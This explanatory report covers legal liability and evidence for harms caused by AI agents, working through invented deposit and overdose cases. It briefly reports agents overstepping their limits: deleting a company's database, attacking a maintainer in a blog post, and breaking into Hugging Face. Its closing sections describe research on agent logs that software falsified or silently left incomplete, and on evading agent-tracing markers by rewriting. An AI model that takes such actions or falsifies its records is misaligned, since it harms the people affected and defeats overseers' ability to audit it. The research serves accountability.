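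This reduction is the basic idea of comparative fault. Most American states once followed a harsher rule, from the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), under which any carelessness by the injured person defeated the claim. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia have kept this rule in some form. In those jurisdictions, the client's 10% share of the fault could cost her the entire $90,000.

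Those four states also use pure joint and several liability. In Virginia, a client who was not at fault could therefore collect the whole loss from a company that was only slightly to blame, but a client with 1% of the fault might collect nothing.

Other states use pure or modified comparative fault. Under the pure version, an injured person who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the loss. The Institute for Legal Reform (2025), a business lobbying group, argues that this encourages weak lawsuits. Under the modified version, which has become more common, people mainly responsible for their own injury recover nothing. Florida dropped pure comparative fault in 2023, and a companion chart by Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018) records that Louisiana adopted a 51% bar for accidents from 1 January 2026.

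Some states with modified comparative fault bar a claim when the injured person is 50% at fault, and others only at 51%. Someone whom a jury finds half responsible therefore recovers nothing in the first group and half the loss in the second. This difference is important because jurors favor round numbers. In Votruba's experiment, almost 16% of those who considered Rick negligent assigned him exactly 50% of the fault.

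Dividing fault among many defendants can also defeat a claim. Wisconsin compares the injured person's fault with each defendant's separately, and bars a claim against any defendant who was less at fault than the injured person. If the client were 30% at fault and the other shares shrank in proportion, the records company would have 28%, the builder 24.5% and the firm 17.5%. She would recover nothing because she would be more at fault than any single company, even though the companies' combined share was 70%. In a state that compares her fault with their combined fault, she could recover $63,000.

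When the client is 10% at fault, the effect of a company's insolvency depends on how a state combines its rules. Some laws reallocate part of an insolvent company's share to a careless claimant as well as to the other defendants. Under such a law, if the records company is insolvent, the remaining parties, including the client, hold 64 percentage points of fault, so the client bears 10/64 of the loss, or about 16%.

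| Rule, with the client 10% at fault | Client recovers if everyone can pay | Client recovers if the records company is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $81,000 | $81,000 |
| Reallocation that includes the client | $81,000 | $75,937.50 |
| Several-only liability | $81,000 | $48,600 |
| Any carelessness bars the claim | $0 | $0 |

In English law, contributory negligence can reduce compensation but never eliminate it, according to the UK taskforce's statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons. The taskforce thought this partial defence could apply to AI harms, particularly if the injured person was using AI commercially. Its examples were a user who ignores the instructions and warnings supplied with a system, and one who fails to step in when errors first appear.

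Private users can also lose part of their compensation if the danger is obvious. In the taskforce's example, an AI system suggests a driving route across soft tidal sands. A user who knows of the hazard but drives across anyway should expect a reduced award for the cost of recovering the car. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that it also matters how much checking the user did.

On this approach, the client's mistake about the four digits would probably count for little. She was a private customer, the agent belonged to the firm, and she had no warning that its records might be out of date. PocketOS would be in a weaker position if it sued Railway in England. It was a commercial user, and a court could reduce its compensation because it kept no recent separate copy of its data despite Railway's warning about backups.

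### When negligence law does not cover lost money

These calculations assume that the client can sue all three companies for negligence. Often she can't, because the economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't result from an injury to the person suing or damage to their property.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how courts limit the losses a claimant can recover. A contractor carelessly cut a power cable, and a factory had to stop work. The factory recovered the value of the metal damaged in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it would have processed if the power had stayed on. The contractor's carelessness caused all of these losses, but the lost profit on further batches didn't come from damage to the factory's property.

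American courts use similar rules. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge gas leak near Los Angeles had forced thousands of residents to leave, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover their lost income in negligence because it feared there was no sensible way to limit who could claim for financial losses from such an accident.

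Agents often cause purely economic loss, because they move money, place orders and cancel bookings, which can do harm without physically injuring anyone. The rental firms that lost their reservations in the PocketOS deletion had a contract with PocketOS but apparently none with Railway or Cursor. If they sued either company in negligence, it could argue that their lost business was purely economic. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property is harder to settle and may depend on the court and on who owned the data.

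The client in the deposit case is in a similar position. She has a contract with the firm but not with the records company or the builder, and her lost $90,000 would probably count as a purely economic loss. The rule has exceptions, including one for careless misinformation, but that exception generally protects people who relied on the information. The firm's agent relied on the old account number, and the client never saw the record.

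The client may not need a negligence claim, because she could rely on her contract with the firm. But the firm might then have no contribution claim for the other $67,500. Under the 1978 Act, another company must contribute only if the injured person could have recovered from it. If the records company and the builder owed her nothing, the firm would have to rely on its own contracts with them.

### How contracts change the shares

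Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important legal framework for AI harms in most commercial settings. Contracts can cap what a supplier pays, exclude promises about how well its product works, or require a customer to cover claims against the supplier. The parties usually agree on these terms before anyone knows who will be at fault.

Liability caps often depend on what the customer paid rather than on how much harm the product could do. For instance, the terms of use that OpenAI introduced for individual users in December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 under that cap.

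Suppose the property firm's contracts with the records company and the builder similarly cap each supplier's liability at what the firm paid it in the past year. The firm paid the records company $6,000 and the builder $12,000. It returns the client's $90,000 and recovers $18,000 from the two suppliers. It bears the remaining $72,000, or 80% of the loss, although the court put its fault at 25%.

An indemnity could leave the firm even worse off. If the firm had promised to cover any claim against the builder that arose from the firm's use of the agent, it might have to reimburse the builder for what the builder paid the client. The builder would then be liable to the client but bear none of the loss. A business that signs such a term takes on the risk of its supplier's carelessness as well as its own, unless the wording or the law limits the promise.

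A cap agreed between the firm and the records company doesn't normally bind the client, who never agreed to it. If she could overcome the economic loss rule, she could sue the records company for more than the cap. Under the 1978 Act, if an agreement limits what the injured person can recover from a company, the same limit applies to contribution from that company. An agreement between the companies can limit or exclude contribution only if it does so expressly, so the firm's lawyers would need to check whether the cap covers contribution claims or only claims for breach of contract.

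Courts don't enforce every such term. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms may have to show that a limit on liability is reasonable. American courts can refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms, and many won't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence. These controls help most when the customer had no chance to negotiate, and are less likely to help a large firm that accepted a cap in return for a lower price.

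### Who is insured?

The injured person can collect little of a company's share of the loss if the company has neither money nor insurance. Ordinary general liability insurance may not cover the loss in the deposit case, because it mainly covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. The records company and the builder would be more likely to need errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in professional or technical services. Insurance against payment fraud might not pay either, because nobody defrauded the firm.

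Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from general policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. These could easily apply to an agent built on a language model. Because the exclusions are optional, two firms that use the same agent may have different cover.

An insurer that pays the client on the firm's behalf can pursue the firm's contribution claims. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, who represent insurers in such recoveries, say insurers routinely miss this chance. If the firm's insurer paid the client $90,000 and never sued the records company or the builder, the insurer would bear the whole loss, whatever percentages a court might have assigned.

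If two of the firm's insurance policies cover the same loss, the insurers divide the bill mainly according to the wording of the policies, not anyone's fault. Suppose the firm ends up owing $22,500, and the policies share losses in proportion to their limits. The insurer with the $1 million limit pays $15,000, and the insurer with the $500,000 limit pays $7,500.

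## When does product liability reach the maker of the model, the agent or the tool?

Product liability law makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products. The injured person needs no contract with the manufacturer and often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A claim could therefore reach companies the person never dealt with, such as the agent builder, the model developer and the tool provider.

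Product liability mainly covers physical harm, so a variant of the deposit case illustrates it better. A patient takes a 10 mg tablet every day until her doctor halves the dose. The drug database that her pharmacy's agent consults still lists 10 mg, so the agent refills the prescription at the old dose, and the overdose injures her. The pharmacy had switched off the step that required a pharmacist to approve the refill. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $90,000. The pharmacy is the deployer, a second company built the agent on a third company's model, and a fourth company runs the database.

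### Three kinds of defect

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The manufacturer is strictly liable for such a defect, no matter how careful it was. A design defect is present in every unit because the intended design is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to warn of a risk.

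Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

The patient has a good argument under either test. Ordinary people don't expect a refill system to double a dose, although a court might decide that they have no settled expectations about how an agent should handle medical records. For the risk-utility test, she could propose an agent that compares each refill with the doctor's latest prescription. The builder might reply that many doctors' systems don't share that information, or that the comparison would delay urgent medicines. This dispute would look much like a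 negligence case, and Herbosch describes the rules on design defects as negligence-based.

Herbosch also explains that most harmful AI outputs result from training, not from production flaws such as a faulty sensor, so courts usually treat them as design defects. This keeps most AI errors outside the strictest part of product liability. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect instead. The argument is strongest when the data failed to meet the developer's own specification, for example if the developer meant to train a medical model only on verified doses but included unverified ones. Without a specification, the product has no intended design to depart from, and every copy of the model has the same weakness. Treating inadequate data as a manufacturing defect would not help the patient, because her wrong dose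 came from the database.

The developer chose to build a model whose outputs vary, so the variation is part of the design. An injured person might still compare an occasional bad output to a cracked bottle in a good batch, for example when an agent handles 999 refills correctly and gets the next one wrong.

Warnings help only if they reach someone who can act on them. Suppose the database company knows that new doses take two days to appear. If it tells the pharmacy, a pharmacist can check recent changes by hand. A pharmacist told only that AI makes mistakes would not know which refills to check. Herbosch notes that many AI systems are so complex that it is hard to convey their risks fully.

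### Is AI software a product in American courts?

These tests apply only to products, and American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The best-known AI case to depart from that tradition is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Setzer had used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to it and that one of the characters encouraged him to kill himself.

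In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims over a chatbot app, which the defendants had argued was a service. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court considered the app a product so long as the alleged defect arose from its design, not from the ideas or expressions within it.

The court ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true. It did not find that the app was defective. The parties then agreed to settle. In January 2026, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed the case and given the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects a long period of further litigation.

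Courts don't all agree with the reasoning in *Garcia*. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes the decision as extending to AI an approach from social media addiction lawsuits, in which courts looked at what a platform's features do. But in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California court refused to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The plaintiffs still won in March 2026 because the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. Whether software is a product therefore matters most to people who can't prove negligence.

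The distinction in *Garcia* between design and expression would help the patient against the agent builder, because she complains that the agent acted on a dose without checking it. It would help her less against the database company, whose error was in the information it supplied. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart much as they use a compass. A dose that software reads and acts on is more like the chart than the encyclopedia, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

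English law is narrower. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that software on its own is unlikely to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Software inside a physical object may be covered, so a person injured by an AI-controlled fridge could have a claim that the patient would not have.

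### Who assembled the agent?

Under the American component parts doctrine, the company that assembles a finished product is responsible for all of it, including defective parts. The maker of a part is liable only if the part itself was defective and that defect caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. For example, a company that sells an ordinary electrical switch isn't liable if a saw manufacturer mounts it where a sleeve can catch it.

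A general-purpose model resembles that switch. If the agent builder never told the model to compare doses, the model developer can argue that it supplied a sound part for someone else's unsafe product. That argument would be weaker if the builder had clearly told the model to compare them and the model had ignored the instruction, because the model itself might then be defective. It would also be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped the builder design the refill process.

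The doctrine assumes that somebody chose the parts before selling the product. Srinivasan points out that an agent may choose its parts while it is working. A court would then have to decide whether that agent's developer is the assembler, even though the developer never specified the parts.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent searches a public directory during the refill and picks a drug database that the builder has never heard of. The builder is still the most convincing assembler, because it wrote the rules for the search. It could object that it didn't choose this database and couldn't have tested it, but it could have limited the agent to a few databases that it had tested. The database company didn't assemble anything, and the pharmacy is a less convincing assembler than the builder because it may have known only that the agent could look up doses.

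The patient might avoid the question by arguing that the search itself is a design defect because an agent that looks up medical doses in an unvetted source is unsafe, whichever source it picks. She would still need to show that a vetted database would have returned the right dose.

### The EU's new rules

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also called Directive 2024/2853, classes software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats AI developers as manufacturers.

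The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but an agent already on sale can come under the new ones if an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it, because the Directive treats the modified version as a new product.

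Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bringing the total to at least four. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

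A directive binds governments, so a patient in a country that is late to implement the Directive normally can't enforce it against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one patient expected. Courts also consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm from that behavior, so it gains little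 by arguing that nobody predicted the agent's mistake.

### The patient's claim against each company

Suppose the same overdose happens in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and the patient loses €90,000. Her best claim is probably against the agent builder. She can argue that the agent is defective, regardless of who supplied the wrong dose, because the builder could foresee that databases would sometimes contain outdated records and should have designed a medicine-dispensing agent to allow for them. The disabled approval step may even help her, because the builder could also foresee that a busy pharmacy would switch it off if it could.

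The builder may also be liable for the database's failings, depending on how the database came to be connected. The Directive covers a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component if the manufacturer supplied it or consented to its connection. Making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, isn't enough.

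| How the agent got the database | Is the builder liable for the database's defects? |
|---|---|
| The builder supplied it as part of the agent | Yes, if the database counts as a related service or as defective software |
| The pharmacy connected it without the builder's consent | No, although the agent may be defective for trusting it |
| The agent found it in an open directory | Unclear: the builder's software made the connection, but the builder never approved this database |

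The claim against the database company depends on why the dose was wrong. If the doctor's update arrived and a bug prevented the software from saving it, the software was defective, and software is a product. If an employee typed the wrong number, the software worked and only the information was wrong. Information is not a product, according to the Directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose).

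However, the recitals also give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. Traffic data is information too, and false data can send a driver into danger. By analogy, a constant supply of dose data to a refill agent would be a component of the agent, and wrong doses could make the agent defective. The comparison is fairly close, but a court would have to reconcile it with the rule about information. The analogy also works only if the builder supplied or approved the database. If the pharmacy connected it independently, the patient would probably need to find a fault in the software.

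The model developer is harder to hold liable. The model is software, so it can count as a defective component even if the builder only uses it over the internet. But the patient would have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a model that repeats the number it receives may be working normally. The developer can also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the builder's agent or from the builder's instructions. If the model was free, open-source software released outside any commercial activity, the Directive doesn't apply to the developer, though the builder could still be liable for the model's defects.

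The pharmacy is mainly a user of the product, so the patient would normally sue it for negligence or breach of contract under national law. The pharmacy would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use or put its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes this rule for companies that sell agents under their own brand. A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then putting it on the market or into service. Switching off the approval step probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification if the builder had offered that as an ordinary setting and considered the risk, but rewriting the agent to remove a compulsory check might.

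### What does the patient have to prove?

The patient must prove a defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Under the Directive, courts apply several presumptions in her favor, which the defendant can rebut. They presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required. They presume the causal link if she proves that the agent was defective and that her injury is typical of such a defect. An overdose is a typical result of a refill system that doesn't check doses, so causation should be the easier part of her case.

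Another presumption, designed for complex technology, applies if the patient would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to use there. The Directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so their courts may have to decide whether it permits the new wording.

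The rules on components reduce the patient's burden further. In the PocketOS deletion, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's model or Cursor's software was more at fault. The patient wouldn't need to show which part of her case's agent was at fault, because the builder is liable for defective components it integrated, including the model. She could sue the builder for an unsafe agent and leave the builder and the model's developer to argue about which part failed.

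Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They can't do so if the defect came from software, updates or related services they control. If the developer updates the model in March and the agent stops comparing doses, a builder that consented to such updates can't avoid liability by showing that the agent worked in January. Manufacturers can also be liable for not providing a safety update.

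Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The builder would struggle to use it here because outdated records are a familiar problem. Countries may also restrict the defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Who pays the patient, and who pays in the end?

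Liability under the Directive is joint and several, so the patient can collect all €90,000 from any manufacturer that is liable. A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the pharmacy's carelessness doesn't lower the amount a manufacturer owes her. The same rule applies if a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective.

Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. A court could reduce the patient's award if she noticed that the new tablets were twice the strength her doctor had ordered and took them anyway. The Directive's example is a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

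Contracts can't limit the patient's rights, so a liability cap in the builder's terms of service has no effect on her claim. Many model developers are American or Chinese, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If she can't identify any such company, she can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

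After paying the patient, the builder can seek contribution from the other liable companies under national law. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree to waive this right against a small enterprise whose software it builds into its product. Suppose the database company was small enough and had such an agreement, and a court put its share at 40% and the builder's at 35%. The builder would bear both shares, or €67,500. The waiver protects small suppliers without reducing the patient's compensation, but it gives builders a reason to check a small supplier's software before relying on it.

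### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only people can claim, not companies. Compensation includes financial losses resulting from these harms, so the patient can recover her lost earnings, but a purely financial loss doesn't qualify.

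The client in the deposit case therefore appears to have no claim under the Directive, because the defective agent cost her $90,000 but didn't injure her or damage her property. American product liability law probably wouldn't help her either, since it also generally excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. The Directive doesn't give those customers a claim against the agent's maker for the money alone.

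A claim by PocketOS would fail for three reasons: it is a company, its database served a business, and Railway recovered the data. Even a self-employed person can't claim for lost data that they used partly for work. If a defective agent wiped a freelance photographer's laptop, the photographer could claim for family pictures but not for clients' pictures. The rule for physical property is more generous and excludes only things used exclusively for work. If the agent made the laptop overheat and burn a desk used for both work and private life, the photographer could claim for the desk.

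Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would need a doctor to certify psychological harm, because reputational damage isn't on the list of compensable harms. Neither are privacy violations or discrimination. People with such losses must rely on other laws, such as data protection rules or national negligence law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left.

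## What records are needed to reconstruct an incident, and who must keep them?

Anyone who brings a claim over an agent's mistake needs evidence of what the agent did and whose software influenced it. A provenance record supplies this evidence by identifying who or what produced each instruction, output and action in a trajectory, and from which inputs. Courts have always divided blame on incomplete evidence, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can assign responsibility for agents' harms without such records. But missing records do leave questions open. For example, the public accounts of the PocketOS deletion don't show whether Cursor's Plan Mode was on, which a good record would settle.

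### The record of the misdirected deposit

The table shows what a record of the deposit case could contain. The dates and details are invented, and the numbers in the third column refer to earlier entries.

| Entry | What happened | Inputs used | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: the firm's finance manager switches off the confirmation step | None | The agent builder, if it hosts the settings |
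| 2 | 10 March: the firm allows the agent to pay out up to $100,000 (permissions, version 6) | None | The agent builder, if it hosts the settings |
| 3 | 2 June, 10:00:00: the client asks for her deposit | None | The client |
| 4 | 10:00:04: the model requests a lookup in the records tool, version 2.3 | 3 | The model developer |
| 5 | 10:00:05: the tool returns an account number ending in 4417 | 4 | The records company |
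| 6 | 10:00:09: the model requests a payment of $90,000 to that account | 3, 5 | The model developer |
| 7 | 10:00:09: the agent's software skips the confirmation step | 1, 6 | The agent builder, if it hosts the agent |
| 8 | 10:00:10: the agent's software sends the payment | 2, 6, 7 | The bank |

Entry 1 is the best evidence that the firm was careless, but it dates from three months before the client's request. A log of the trajectory alone would show that no confirmation took place, but not who decided to skip it, so the record must also include changes to the agent's settings.

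Entry 2 must list the permissions in force at the time of the payment. If the firm lowered the limit to $10,000 after the loss, its current settings would wrongly make it look as if the agent had exceeded its authority. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a system called Matrix that links each decision to the version of the policy behind it and keeps the old versions. Tool versions matter for the same reason. If the records company fixed a fault in version 2.4, an investigator who tested the current tool might find nothing wrong.

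Entry 5 must contain the tool's exact output. If it contained only "account found", nobody could tell whether the tool had returned the wrong number or the model had miscopied the right one. The full output might also include the date of the last update, and an old date would have given the agent a reason to ask the client. Entries 4 and 6 should include the full prompt and the model's version and settings, because an investigator would need them to rerun the trajectory.

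### Why a list in time order is not enough

Suppose that, just before the payment, the agent also opened the client's lease in the firm's own files, and the lease gave the same old account number. A list in time order would show the lookup, the opening of the lease and the payment, but not whether the number in the payment came from the tool or the lease. If it came from the tool, the records company contributed to the loss, but if it came from the lease, the firm supplied the wrong number itself.

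An investigator also cannot assume that an action used whatever came just before it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that a tool call may use something from many steps earlier, while neighboring calls may be unrelated. Their software tries to rebuild the missing links from an ordinary log. It adds a link when a later call contains an exact identifier from an earlier output, such as a filename or web address. It treats looser matches, such as shared values, only as candidates, which a language model then helps to sort. The software keeps the kinds of link separate so that a reader can see how well supported each one is. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 links in ten trajectories by hand to test the method, but the full evaluation is still under way.

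Matching would not show where the number in the example came from, because the tool's output and the lease both contain it. The agent builder could avoid this problem by recording the number's source as the agent acts. For instance, the payment tool could refuse digits typed by the model and accept only a reference to a stored record. The log would then show which record supplied the number.

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for describing such links. Its three basic categories are entities (things such as pieces of data), activities (things that happen) and agents (people, organizations or programs with some responsibility for an activity). "Agent" here is broader than "AI agent". In the deposit case, the tool's output is an entity, and the payment is an activity that used it. The firm and its software are both agents associated with the payment,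 but PROV doesn't determine which of them is legally responsible.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary with categories for AI agents, their tool calls, model calls, prompts and responses. The researchers tried it on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses which settings to use. One bad choice can spoil later layers, so the researchers wanted to trace a decision back through the prompt to the sensor data. The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished. The software stored only the agent's name and ID, although the vocabulary has room for the version numbers that the deposit case would need.

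Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. An OpenTelemetry trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times and the larger operation it belonged to. A trace of the deposit case would show that the lookup and the payment were part of the same run, but not necessarily that the payment used the result of the lookup. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI also leave out the text of prompts and outputs unless a company chooses to include it. A company that kept this default could prove that its agent called the records tool but have no record of the number the tool returned.

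### How does tampering show?

After the loss, the firm would have a motive to alter entry 1, and the records company to alter entry 5. A hash-linked log makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changed the account number in entry 5, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 6.

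Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote an entry. If the records company's tool signed every output with a secret key, the company could hardly deny having returned the number ending in 4417, and the firm could not change the number without invalidating the signature.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and hide the change by recalculating every hash after it. To detect this, another party must already hold a copy of a later hash. The system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, therefore lets operators store the latest hash somewhere they can't rewrite it.

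*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores hashes on a public blockchain, so that two companies don't have to agree on a trusted third party before a dispute. For each action, the recorder logs what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources and code the agent used, and whether another agent had delegated the task.

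They tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. Linked hashes alone exposed every change of order, but only nine in ten edits and deletions. The hashes missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Grouping the entries into batches with a combined hash exposed these changes too. Only the copies on the blockchain exposed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions of events and shows them to different people. The recorder raised no false alarms.

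### A sealed log can still be false

These methods protect an entry once it is written, but they can't show that it was true or that the log is complete. The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software. The researchers then made one program falsify its own hash-linked log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hashes verified in all 28 runs.

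Logs can also be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected some of its model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

Even a careful reader often misses that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues showed AI and human readers a mix of altered and unaltered logs, all unlabeled. The most cautious of three AI models spotted 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, spotted 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

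Comparing the log with a record kept by someone else worked much better. A second recorder, placed outside the agent's software, copied all traffic with the model and noted which programs ran and which files changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. The tasks were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so these results may not hold for agents that work for days or use many companies' tools.

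In the deposit case, several parties besides the firm would have their own records. The bank can confirm the payment, and the records company can confirm what its tool returned. The model developer's copy of the prompt is less conclusive, because it shows only what the agent's software passed on. If that software had already changed the account number, the false number would appear in both the firm's log and the developer's. The evidence is weakest on who switched off the confirmation step, because the firm may hold the only record if it hosts its own settings.

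A log that one party controls is still useful evidence against that party. If the firm's log shows that its finance manager disabled the check, a court has little reason to doubt it, because the firm would gain nothing by inventing the entry.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why some claims are much easier to disprove than to prove. Suppose a firm tells a court that an employee approved every payment over $50,000. If the bank's records show one such payment that isn't on a complete list of approvals, the claim is false. To prove the claim, the firm would need independent records covering every large payment, because its own log might have left some out. If the list of approvals were lost, nobody could tell whether the claim was true.

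### Which agent acted, and on whose behalf?

A log also has to identify the agent. In an example from Zhao, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent its own account would remove this doubt.

A note in the agent's log that an employee clicked "OK" doesn't show what the employee approved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a draft on agent identity in September 2026. According to Zhao, the draft requires such a confirmation to be tied to a permission from a separate server. In the deposit case, a permission that specified the $90,000 and the account ending in 4417 would be good evidence that the employee approved that payment, but it would not show whether the employee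 had checked the account number against anything.

It is harder to identify an agent that belongs to a stranger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to learn whose agents they were. The company that hosts an agent's model often knows which customer account is paying for it, but can't tell which of its many sessions caused a particular harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting the two sides with planted markers:

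1. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It asks model providers to search their logs for the marker around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match identifies the customer account and can warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a court order.

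If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, a simple code is enough. The researchers recovered every code they placed in conversations and in the server responses of hacking challenges. On web pages, some codes disappeared when other software summarized the page before the agent's model read it.

An owner who wants to hide can destroy any code by rewriting all incoming text, so the researchers instead used features of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. They planted five features at a time and counted a match if a provider's software found at least three of them in a conversation, or four in the other settings. The table gives the results, including those against an owner who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any they found.

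| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting defeated the method in most conversations, though it damaged the text. In a separate test with nine features per conversation, rewriting removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers, but the provider could still find 84.7% of the marked conversations.

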